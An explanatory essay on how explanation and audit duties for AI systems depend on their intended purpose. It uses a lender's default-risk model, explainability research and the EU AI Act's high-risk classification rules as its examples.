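# Explanation and audit requirements for AI systems according to their intended use

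## What intended purpose, explanation and audit mean

Explanation and audit requirements are duties of the people who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Explaining means giving someone the reasons for a system's output. Auditing means checking the system against stated criteria. The duties come from statutes, regulators' guidance and organisations' own rules, and how strict they are depends largely on what the system is for. For example, a bank might use the same software to sort its incoming post and to decide who gets a mortgage. The duties would usually be stricter for mortgage decisions, because a wrong refusal can prevent someone from buying a house, while a missorted letter wastes about ten minutes.

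Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to help it decide on loan applications. The model computes the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay) from three facts: her debt ratio (how much she owes relative to what she earns), the payments she has missed, and the length of her credit history. The lender approves applicants below a cut-off of 10% and refuses those above it. It refuses one applicant because the model predicts a 20% chance of default. If the prediction is accurate, about four in five applicants like her would have repaid. The refusal also depends on the cut-off, which somebody at the lender chose. If the cut-off had been 25%, the lender would have approved her with the same prediction.

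### Purpose, capability and use

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bases many of its duties on a system's *intended purpose*. The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. This doesn't cover uses the provider has in mind but hasn't documented, or uses that are merely possible.

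The *intended purpose* of the lender's model is the use described in its instructions, which might be to estimate default risk for adults applying for personal loans, with a loan officer reviewing every refusal. Its *capabilities* are wider, since a model that turns three numbers into a probability of non-payment could also screen tenants or pick which existing customers to phone about arrears. Its *actual use* is what the lender's staff do with it, which may not match the instructions.

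The Act also uses the term *reasonably foreseeable misuse* for use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, loan officers who are short of time may stop reviewing refusals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state explicitly that such misuse falls outside the intended purpose. Capability and purpose are harder to distinguish when a provider markets a system as good for nearly anything, because under the draft guidelines the intended purpose then includes any high-risk uses that the provider has not consistently ruled out. This matters most for general-purpose AI systems, such as chat assistants.

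The Act also defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. So a claim that a model is "95% accurate" describes its performance only if it specifies what the model is accurate at and for whom. A model that predicts defaults well among a bank's long-standing customers may do badly with people who have just moved to the country and have no credit history.

An AI system's purpose has consequences for three parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. If the lender bought its model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender built the model for itself, it is both. The *affected person* is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system,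 in this case the applicant. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's copy of the text as amended in 2026, shows that the Act applies to affected persons located in the Union, although its list of definitions has no entry for them.

In the AI Act, a *high-risk system* is one whose intended purpose brings it under the Act's strict requirements, whether or not anyone has shown it to be dangerous. This differs from a *high-stakes decision*, which is one that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights, whatever the system's legal class. For example, refusing someone a loan is a high-stakes decision in both Ohio and Lyon, even though the AI Act doesn't apply to an Ohio lender with Ohio customers.

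### Explaining a model and explaining an output

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) starts from the dictionary definition of explaining something, which is making it plain or comprehensible. The paper distinguishes this from transparency, which only requires that information be open to scrutiny. A lender that published its model's code would be transparent, but a loan applicant would almost certainly not understand the lender's decision any better.

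Researchers call an explanation of a whole model *global* and an explanation of a single output *local*. A global explanation of the lender's model would describe how the three inputs affect the prediction across all applicants. A local one would give the reasons this applicant's prediction was 20%. Inferring one from the other isn't safe, because length of credit history may matter little for most applicants and still determine the prediction for someone whose history is four months long.

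Explanations also differ in where they come from. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) distinguishes explanations derived directly from the model that makes the decisions from those derived from a second, surrogate model. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Suppose the lender used a scorecard, with fixed points for each missed payment, each band of debt ratio and each year of history. A clerk could redo the applicant's sum on paper, and that sum would be the explanation. Many models are too complex for this. The bank fraud detector in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), for example, combines 250 decision trees over 87 inputs. For such models, people use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards.

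One common kind of post-hoc explanation is the *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the output. For the refused applicant, it might attribute most of the gap between her 20% and the average applicant's prediction to missed payments. Another is the *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone earning £30,000 a year but would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. She can use this explanation without knowing anything about how the model works.

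Explanations can also be wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. If the lender's letter cites missed payments when the 20% came mostly from a short credit history, the letter will still look sensible, and the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms and use "post hoc" as another name for local explanation. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that others reserve "interpretability" for how far an expert can understand a model's internal workings, but they don't strictly separate the two words themselves. There is good reason to separate at least "local" and "post hoc", because the scorecard gives a local explanation that is not post hoc.

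### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Dhar and colleagues sort the audiences for explanations into four groups, according to their goals and what they already know. In the lender's case, these are the applicant, the loan officer, the auditor and the engineers who built the model.

The applicant wants to contest the refusal, and she may also want to understand it or do better next time. Wachter and colleagues count all of these as proper aims of an explanation. Contesting requires the most detail, because she needs something definite to dispute. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives this as one reason for disclosing the data behind a decision, since a person can then object that some of it was incorrect or irrelevant. If the lender tells her it counted three missed payments, she can dispute that with bank statements showing one,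 but she can't dispute much if it tells her only that her score was too low. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) point out in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that companies have reason to build explanations that serve the people making decisions, and much less reason to build ones that help the people affected contest them. They name loans as one of the settings where this is a problem, and argue that an explanation may often have to include information about the person's legal rights to be useful for contesting a decision.

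An operator, such as the loan officer, has to decide whether to rely on the output or overrule it, sometimes at large scale. The fraud detector handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08% are fraudulent. It catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of what it flags is fraud, which implies that it flags about 1,100 legitimate payments a day. The system blocks payments automatically unless an analyst steps in. To see which blocks to lift, the analyst needs reasons quickly, and in terms of the transaction itself, such as an unfamiliar device.

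Compliance staff at the same bank instead want logs that nobody can alter undetected, from which they can reconstruct any blocking decision months later. They need explanations for the same reason auditors do, to check the system's decisions. An auditor of the lender's model would want such records for individual refusals and an explanation of the model as a whole, and would also want to know whether the reasons in the letters match what the model computed. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality regulators and auditors look for can conflict with the simplicity that end-users want.

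Developers want explanations that help them repair the model. For example, a global explanation might show that predicted risk rises sharply for applicants with zero years of credit history, and engineers might then find that the application form stores a blank field as a zero. A refusal letter wouldn't have revealed this error, and an applicant could do little with a chart of the model's behaviour across thousands of other applicants. Beaudouin and colleagues make the same point with a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Engineers need a detailed record of the car's decision-making to work out why it failed, while the driver needs to know at the time that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist and that she must intervene.

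The four groups are a simplification. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that stakeholders do not always fall into distinct groups. A developer who helps with an audit, for example, is temporarily doing an auditor's job. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) uses five groups, including regulators, and Mansi and colleagues add the lawyers who represent people in court. Choosing a type of model doesn't ensure that people get the explanation they need. The scorecard doesn't help an applicant who never sees it, and *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for combining explanation methods, points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the recipient's need.

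### Auditing a system

An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its maker, its user or an outside party. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, also include people and organisational units among the things one can audit. This is sensible in the lender's case, where an auditor might compare the model's predictions with what borrowers went on to repay, or examine whether loan officers really do review refusals. Either way, the criteria have to exist beforehand. Mökander and colleagues distinguish auditing from publishing a code of conduct because an audit is meant to show adherence to a predefined baseline.

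In an *internal audit*, the organisation that makes or uses the system examines it; in an *external audit*, an outsider does. Insiders usually have better access, but outsiders have less reason to be lenient. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) draws on work by Metcalf and colleagues to divide accountability into three jobs: supplying information about the system, judging the system, and deciding what has to change. A developer that does all three alone has a conflict of interest, and no outside body can compel it to act. US bank supervisors try to reduce this problem within banks by recommending that criticism of a model come from independent teams with enough influence to get it changed. An internal audit may well find the faults, but it gives outsiders much weaker evidence that the auditors looked hard.

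The AI Act's version of an audit is the *conformity assessment*, the procedure by which a provider or an outside body establishes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Mökander and colleagues, writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, interpreted it as a form of auditing. They wanted stronger safeguards for assessments that rest on the provider's internal checks.

### Why one cannot stand in for the other

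Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to the lender, which refuses 400 from one group and 200 from the other. The applicant with the 20% prediction belongs to the group with 400 refusals. Her letter gives the prediction, the cut-off and the main reason, missed payments. Even if all 600 refusal letters are true and faithful to the model, she cannot learn from hers that the lender refuses her group at twice the rate of the other, because the rates depend on all 2,000 decisions and her letter covers only one. Wachter and colleagues favour individual explanations but concede that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better for finding systematic bias. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) notes that popular methods such as LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions, so they don't provide a model of the whole from which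 one could easily calculate a measure of fairness between groups.

An auditor who has the 40% and 20% figures can report the gap and investigate it, for instance by asking whether the groups differ in missed payments or whether the model overstates the risk for one of them. But the applicant could not learn from his tables whether she was refused because of her debts, her missed payments or her short history. The ICO's guidance allows for giving people both kinds of information, about how an organisation keeps its system fair in general and about what happened in the particular case. The lender would need to do separate work to supply each.

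A single explanation sometimes reveals a bias. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, with race as one of the inputs, and found counterfactuals in which black students' predicted grades would change if their race did. That is evidence that the model's treatment of those students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The lender's model doesn't take ethnicity as an input, so no explanation in terms of its three inputs could mention ethnicity, however closely the length of a credit history correlates with how recently someone's family arrived in the country.

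*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tries to join the two levels with a tool that tests whether a protected characteristic changed the outcome of each decision. The tool then gives a compliance team a ranked list of the individual decisions behind a group disparity, with their causes. It can do this because someone runs it on the whole pool of candidates. A rejected candidate who received only her own entry from that list would know more about her case than the refused borrower knows about hers, but she still would not know how the rest of her group had fared.

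## Why the use of a system should set what its makers owe

Nobody would expect the lender to explain or audit its mail-sorting software the way it does its loan refusals. Several arguments support treating the two differently, and they rest on separate premises, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

### Harm depends on the use

The lender could use the same default model to refuse loans and to decide which existing customers to phone first about a late payment. If a prediction is wrong, a loan applicant may be unable to buy the car she needs for work, while an existing customer only gets an unnecessary phone call. A rule based on technique would have to treat both uses alike.

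Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on who or what makes it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that all children must be "explicable". US banking law already works this way for loans. Beaudouin and colleagues report that banks must give the principal reasons for a refusal whether or not an algorithm produced it.

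The technique a system uses affects how hard it is to explain a decision and how long a fault stays hidden, but not whether the decision needs explaining. An opaque model can rely on race, or on something irrelevant, without anyone noticing, and Robbins acknowledges that this is why people started demanding explanations from AI in particular.

People can easily misjudge which uses are harmless. Robbins discusses software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it can't cause harm, because an operator whose software misses an arrest is no worse off than one without the software. This is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. An operator who has learned to trust the software may take the absence of an alert as reassurance.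 Robbins concedes that it would be very difficult to show that an algorithm carries no risk.

### An explanation has to let someone do something

Kaminski writes in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019) that "the substance of other underlying legal rights often dictates the substance of transparency". If the refused applicant has a right to correct her data, she needs to see the three missed payments that the lender counted. If she has a right against discrimination, she needs to know which factors the lender used. Selbst and Powles similarly argue in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the explanation provisions of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) should at least enable people to exercise their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, quotes Kaminski's passage in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision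 making* (2026) and applies the same reasoning to the AI Act.

A 2017 court case that Beaudouin and colleagues describe shows how demanding an explanation requirement can be. The Houston school district scored its teachers with an algorithm, and the court found that teachers had to be able to replicate their scores to check them for errors. To do that, they needed the equations, source code and decision rules. Someone wondering why Netflix recommended a series needs none of that, because she can watch something else.

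Robbins instead wants the explanation to go mainly to the person using the algorithm, who can then accept or overrule the output. An applicant who learns that her debt ratio counted against her can't easily judge whether it was high enough to justify a refusal, whereas a loan officer can. This seems right, but the applicant is more likely than the officer to notice that the debt figure is wrong. The refusal therefore calls for two explanations, one for each of them, and Robbins accepts that people may sometimes need an explanation to contest a decision.

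Kaminski's argument, though, settles what an explanation should contain only when people already have rights to exercise. If the law gave refused applicants nothing to correct or contest, her argument alone wouldn't show that the lender owed them anything.

### Explaining and auditing cost something

Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs of explanations: design work, lost accuracy, storage of decision logs, exposure of trade secrets, conflicts with aims such as security and privacy, less freedom to decide differently later, and slower innovation. Some of these fall on the public. For instance, European border gates that match faces to passports should generally store no personal data. This protects travellers' privacy, but it means that a traveller whom the gate rejects cannot find out why. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that society should require an explanation only when its benefits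 exceed its costs, and that the benefits generally rise with the potential harm.

In their most striking example, money laundering, they cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of global GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of that money under existing controls. Banks give explainability as one reason for not adopting better detectors, so a strict duty to explain could leave a lot of crime undetected. A full assessment would also count the customers whose accounts a bank freezes by mistake, who would want to know why.

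Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a system loses by being explainable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and Cynthia Rudin has argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. The cost argument doesn't depend on a trade-off, since logs and design work cost money even if accuracy doesn't suffer.

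The larger difficulty is deciding who should do the weighing. Many of the costs are hard to quantify, and Beaudouin and colleagues suggest scoring them as low, medium or high. Two honest firms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system. A lender also has little reason to pay for explanations that mainly help its applicants, so there is a case for a regulator to set the level of explanation required for each kind of use.

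### A declared purpose gives an auditor something to test

Software engineers traditionally verify a program by comparing its behaviour with a precise and complete description of its intended behaviour. Beaudouin and colleagues report that writing such a description for a neural network is considered the hardest part of verifying one this way. A declared purpose is far less detailed, but an auditor can still use it. For example, "Estimate default risk for adults applying for personal loans" shows whom to sample and which output to check, although it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

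Suppose the auditor runs the lender's model on loans made before the lender adopted it. The model predicts that 20% of borrowers who had recently arrived in the country would default, but only 8% did. If the declared purpose covers all adult applicants, the model has a defect and the provider should fix it. If the purpose excludes people with less than two years of credit history, the model may be sound and the lender is using it on the wrong people. Without a declared purpose, the auditor can report the discrepancy but has much less basis for saying who should correct it.

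This argument is only as good as the declaration, which the provider writes and the lender's staff may not follow.

### Other ways to set the duties

The simplest alternative is to require explanations from all AI systems. Robbins collects several such principles, including a 2018 guideline from the Public Voice coalition that gives everyone a right to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them. People often can't tell that a decision has wronged them until they see the reasons, so a rule that requires evidence of harm first may never apply. A universal duty would avoid this problem and spare regulators from having to guess which uses are dangerous. But Beaudouin and colleagues consider a general duty on private firms disproportionate, and note that a grocer doesn't have to explain why it stopped stocking a brand of crisps. They also borrow the example of a smart toaster, whose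 maker might drop the product if the toaster had to explain why the bread was ready.

Another option is to base duties on what a system can do. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, mentions a version of this, in which regulators allow only models simple enough for people to explain comprehensively. The case for using capability is strongest for general-purpose systems. If a chat assistant can help someone break into a bank's computers, it is dangerous even if it is sold as a writing aid, and its provider can test for that ability before selling it. But capability is a poor guide to what a lender owes its applicants. A scorecard that a clerk can add up on paper has almost no capabilities in this sense, yet using it can still lead to unfair refusals. Duties based on capability make sense for risks that no declared purpose would reveal, alongside duties based on use.

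Regulators could instead wait and measure a system's effects. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from the systems. Buijsman describes a related argument by Krishnan (2020) that auditors can identify discrimination from the distribution of outcomes without explaining the model. An auditor could compare the lender's 40% and 20% refusal rates this way. Mistaken refusals are harder to measure, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Measurement also starts only after the system has affected people, and a provider needs to know what to build before then.

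Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, puts liability first. She thinks all commercial software should come with records of what people did to build, release and run it, since the law can hold only people accountable. She would let vendors decide how far to explain a model's internal workings. If they are liable for what their systems do, they can make their own trade-offs between transparency and performance. Bryson compares this to a bank audit, in which the auditor examines the accounts without needing a map of the employees' synapses.

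The comparison is good for audits, but liability works best when the victim knows something went wrong. A pedestrian knows when a car has hit her, but a loan applicant rejected because of someone else's missed payments knows only that she was rejected, so she can hardly sue over the error. Bryson's other recommendations would partly fix this. She says that probably all AI affecting people who didn't build it should keep logs or let someone vary the inputs and see when the output changes. She also varies the duty by use, suggesting that robots regularly overwrite their logs and that tax or loan services might keep theirs for years.

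Robbins's own proposal is stricter than a duty based on purpose. He would keep machine learning out of any decision that requires an explanation. He argues that a person can check an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that people who already know this can write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

A lender may know that debt ratio, missed payments and length of credit history are all acceptable considerations without knowing how much weight each deserves. It can estimate the weights from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as an applicant's star sign, without being able to list every good reason in advance.

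His main point, that the duty belongs to the decision, does show a weakness in using purpose as the criterion. The lender's model has one purpose but contributes to both approvals and refusals, and few people demand reasons for an approval. However, the provider has to design the software before anyone uses it to make a decision, and the intended purpose is its best forecast of what those decisions will be. The purpose can therefore reasonably determine what the provider must make possible, while the particular decision determines what the lender must explain.

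### Can proven reliability replace an explanation?

The argument so far assumes that high-stakes decisions need an explanation, which *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) disputes for medicine. As Buijsman summarises the argument, doctors have often used effective treatments without a theory of why they work, so it would be odd to hold AI to a higher standard. London considers it unwarranted to put explainability ahead of accuracy where people don't understand the underlying causes. Doing so would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

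Buijsman replies that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to use it. In one experiment he describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mostly because they stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman acknowledges that the common kinds of explanation improved decisions little or not at all in most studies, although a few designed for a specific task did help. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, in which case patients wouldn't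 get the full benefit of the extra accuracy.

A large Swedish trial avoids the problem by measuring what happens after doctors have used the AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares breast cancer screening with and without AI. The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

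Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The trial mainly tested whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates showed that AI was no worse, but the 12% difference wasn't statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

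These percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. So screening with AI found roughly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra detections were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and some might never have caused symptoms. The figures don't show how many of each there were. Even so, this is strong evidence that the whole procedure, including the radiologists, works at least as well as the old one. It is much weaker evidence for other uses of the same software, such as letting it clear scans that no radiologist has read.

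The trial's figures imply that about three in ten women called back for more tests had cancer. That is useful to a woman who is called back, but she can't learn from it whether she has cancer or what looked suspicious on her scan. A woman who is cleared can learn that an interval cancer is unlikely, but not whether only one radiologist looked at her scan because of the AI's score. The trial's results are averages over tens of thousands of women, and even a larger trial wouldn't explain one woman's result.

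The woman who gets called back may not need the software's reasons very much, because further imaging or a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. The refused borrower can't prove that she would have repaid a loan she never got. The patient and the clinic also both want the right diagnosis, whereas a lender can reduce its losses by refusing whole groups in which most people would have repaid. A trial might well show that the lender's model reduces defaults, but this applicant's file could still contain a stranger's missed payments. London's argument is therefore convincing for screening, where a trial has tested the actual use and doctors can check a positive result. The accuracy of a lender's model isn't enough to make it convincing for loans.

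### A mathematical limit on simple explanations

Rao argues more abstractly for basing explanation duties on purpose. He treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function *g* that approximates *f* and that people can interpret. He measures how complex each function is by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. His theorem is that if *K(g)* < *K(f)* − *c*, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the reference computer, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input.

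An explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. If the simpler function *g* matched the model *f* on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* would be no more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error all at once. He recommends setting requirements separately for each purpose. A *purpose-specific explanation requirement*, as he defines it, specifies the inputs that matter for the purpose, the acceptable class of explanations, a cap on their complexity and the largest tolerable error. The requirement is feasible if some explanation in that class stays under the cap and keeps the error tolerable on those inputs.

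The refused applicant might need an explanation only for inputs close to her own, and a few sentences might be enough if they correctly describe which side of the cut-off she would fall on. An auditor might need a decision tree that covers all applicants, but accept that it disagrees with the model in 1% of cases. Rao argues that explanations covering only a small region of inputs can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. This is clearly true when the region is so small that the prediction barely changes within it, because a single number is then enough. His proof for larger regions is less secure, because he doesn't count the bits needed to store the different predictions inside them.

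Deriving a policy from the theorem requires several further premises. One is that explanations imitate the whole model, which many don't. The short statement "We would have approved you with a debt ratio of 30%" can be exactly true of a very complicated model, because it makes no claim about anyone else. Rao leaves such counterfactual explanations to future work.

Another premise, that program length measures how hard something is for people to understand, is open to doubt. A telephone directory would take a long program to reproduce, yet anyone can use it, and a few lines of code can produce behaviour that baffles experts. Rao also lists better measures of human understanding as future work.

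The case for the policy also depends on the errors being important. The theorem guarantees that the explanation fails on at least one input, but not that any real applicant will ever have that input. Whether the explanation in a refusal letter is wrong for one applicant in 20 or one in 20 million matters a great deal, and the lender would have to test its explanations to find out. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as models become more complex, but the lower bound he relies on is the smallest possible change in a single output, which needn't grow with complexity. For a model that outputs a probability, that change can be arbitrarily small. An imperfect explanation can also be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

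Finally, Rao presents a theorem that the best regulation allows less error in explanations for riskier uses. The proof starts from the premise that riskier uses require stricter limits on error. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about harm that the mathematics doesn't establish.

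## Classifying a system by its intended purpose

The EU AI Act lists the uses of AI that legislators judged harmful enough to need strict rules. Before selling a system, a provider has to work out whether the list covers it by answering five questions in order: whether the software is an AI system, what its purpose is, whether that purpose makes it high-risk, whether an exemption applies, and whether the system profiles people, in which case it can't be exempt. If the system is high-risk, both the provider and the deployers who use it have duties.

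The Act's wording is open to interpretation, and the Commission was due to publish guidelines on it by February 2026. It missed that deadline, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and released a draft on 19 May. In early December 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the draft. Even a final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the draft is the best available indication of how enforcement authorities will read the Act.

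### Whether the software is an AI system

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission points out that this excludes some software, even some that makes decisions automatically. The lender's default model probably qualifies if software estimated its weights from past loans. A scorecard is harder to classify. If a committee chose the points for each missed payment, the program only adds them up, and it is hard to see what it infers. If the scorecard isn't AI, an applicant refused a mortgage because of it would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law. The case for calling it AI is stronger if the lender estimated the points statistically.

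### Reading the purpose from the documents

Under Article 3(12) of the Act, the provider's own documents and statements are the evidence for the intended purpose. The European Commission would count contracts, terms of service and usage policies among them. The intended purpose depends on what these materials show as a whole.

Suppose the software firm that sells the lender its model describes the model in the instructions as a tool for analysing loan portfolios, and its terms of service forbid customers to use it for decisions about individuals. But the sales brochure shows a loan officer working through a list of applicants in order of risk. Under the draft guidelines, the ban doesn't keep the model out of the high-risk class, because the brochure promotes the use that the terms forbid. To keep it out, the firm would have to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all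 its materials.

This makes it harder to avoid the rules through small print, but nearly all the evidence still comes from the provider. If a salesperson tells a bank in conversation that the portfolio tool is also very good at selecting borrowers, that may well count as a statement by the provider, but an inspector is unlikely to hear about it.

The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, even if no one has used it yet. A system with several purposes is high-risk if any of them is on the list. For credit scores, the draft limits the compliance check to the high-risk purpose, so a firm whose score also helps banks plan their marketing wouldn't have to show that the marketing use meets the requirements. A deployer that later gives the system a new, high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties.

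### The product route

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), applies when the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The software in the Swedish mammography trial could also be high-risk under Article 6(1) if a provider sold it in the EU as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

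The EU clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026 because the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Being part of a regulated product isn't enough. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would have a safety function, but software that predicts which floor will be busiest would not. The regulation also clarifies that manufacturers subject to the requirement for an outside assessment don't always have to use one. If the product law lets them choose a procedure based on official technical standards, they keep that choice when they add high-risk AI.

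The lender's model isn't part of any such product, so only the other route, Article 6(2), can make it high-risk.

### The list in Annex III

Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so working in one of these areas doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. The list includes AI that assesses someone's risk for life or health insurance, but not for car insurance. The Commission can add or remove uses, subject to conditions in the Act, which also provides for a yearly review.

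The annex includes some uses that people might intuitively consider harmless. For example, Robbins considered the cardiac arrest software harmless, but the annex covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, so the software's provider would probably have to treat it as high-risk.

The entry for lending, point 5(b), covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or to establish their credit score. Creditworthiness means someone's ability and willingness to pay. The entry exists because a credit assessment often determines whether people can get essential services, and it can discriminate against them. The entry also covers an agency that computes scores and passes them to banks, even though the agency never decides on a loan. It applies to models that score people for access to housing as well, so the default model would also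 be high-risk if its provider sold it for screening tenants.

The draft guidelines narrow this entry because the area's heading refers to *essential* services. Ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and credit card limits count as essential, but premium credit cards, borrowing to trade shares and special loans for leisure or travel do not. A provider can avoid the high-risk class only by showing that its system is solely for non-essential services. The same model with the same three inputs could therefore be high-risk when it decides on car loans but not when it decides on honeymoon loans. Wrongly counting a stranger's missed payments would be the same error in both cases, but the draft gives more weight to what the applicant stands to lose. The lender's model is high-risk because its personal loans can pay for a car as well as a honeymoon.

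A separate system that only sets interest rates falls outside the entry, even if it uses a credit score as an input, while a system that both scores borrowers and sets their rates falls inside it. This distinction may seem artificial to a borrower quoted 19% instead of 7%, since a high enough rate works much like a refusal.

### Human involvement and linked systems

According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by requiring a loan officer to approve every decision. Whether a use is on the high-risk list depends only on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight took a system out of the class. In practice, a human reviewer also isn't much of a guarantee. Buijsman's examples include recruiters who did worse with a more accurate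 system, apparently because they made less effort.

Splitting the software into separate programs doesn't exempt it either. Suppose the firm sold the default model as three programs: one extracts missed payments from bank statements, one sorts applicants into debt bands, and one combines the results into a probability. The first program alone might look like harmless data processing. But under the draft, systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual count as one system, and none of them can claim an exemption separately. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't feed into the assessment of the individual case.

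### The four exemptions

A system listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk class if it does one of four kinds of limited work described in Article 6(3), on the grounds that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect people's rights.

The first exemption is for narrow procedural tasks, such as converting documents to text, finding duplicates, or filing documents into fixed categories. It doesn't cover software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful", because that involves a judgement about the case.

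Another covers software that improves the result of work a person has already completed. A program that corrects the grammar in a loan officer's refusal letter would qualify, but one that rereads the file and proposes approving the loan would not, because the improvement mustn't change anyone's rights or economic position.

Under the third exemption, software may compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out inconsistencies, such as a branch refusing applicants whom it would have approved last year. It can report the discrepancy and give details, but a person must properly review the case before anyone changes the decision. This is the most permissive of the four exemptions because the comparison can lead to a different outcome.

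Finally, preparatory tasks take place before the assessment and must have very little influence on it. Software that shows the officer the relevant lending rules would qualify because it gives her general information, but software that recommends what to do with this applicant would not.

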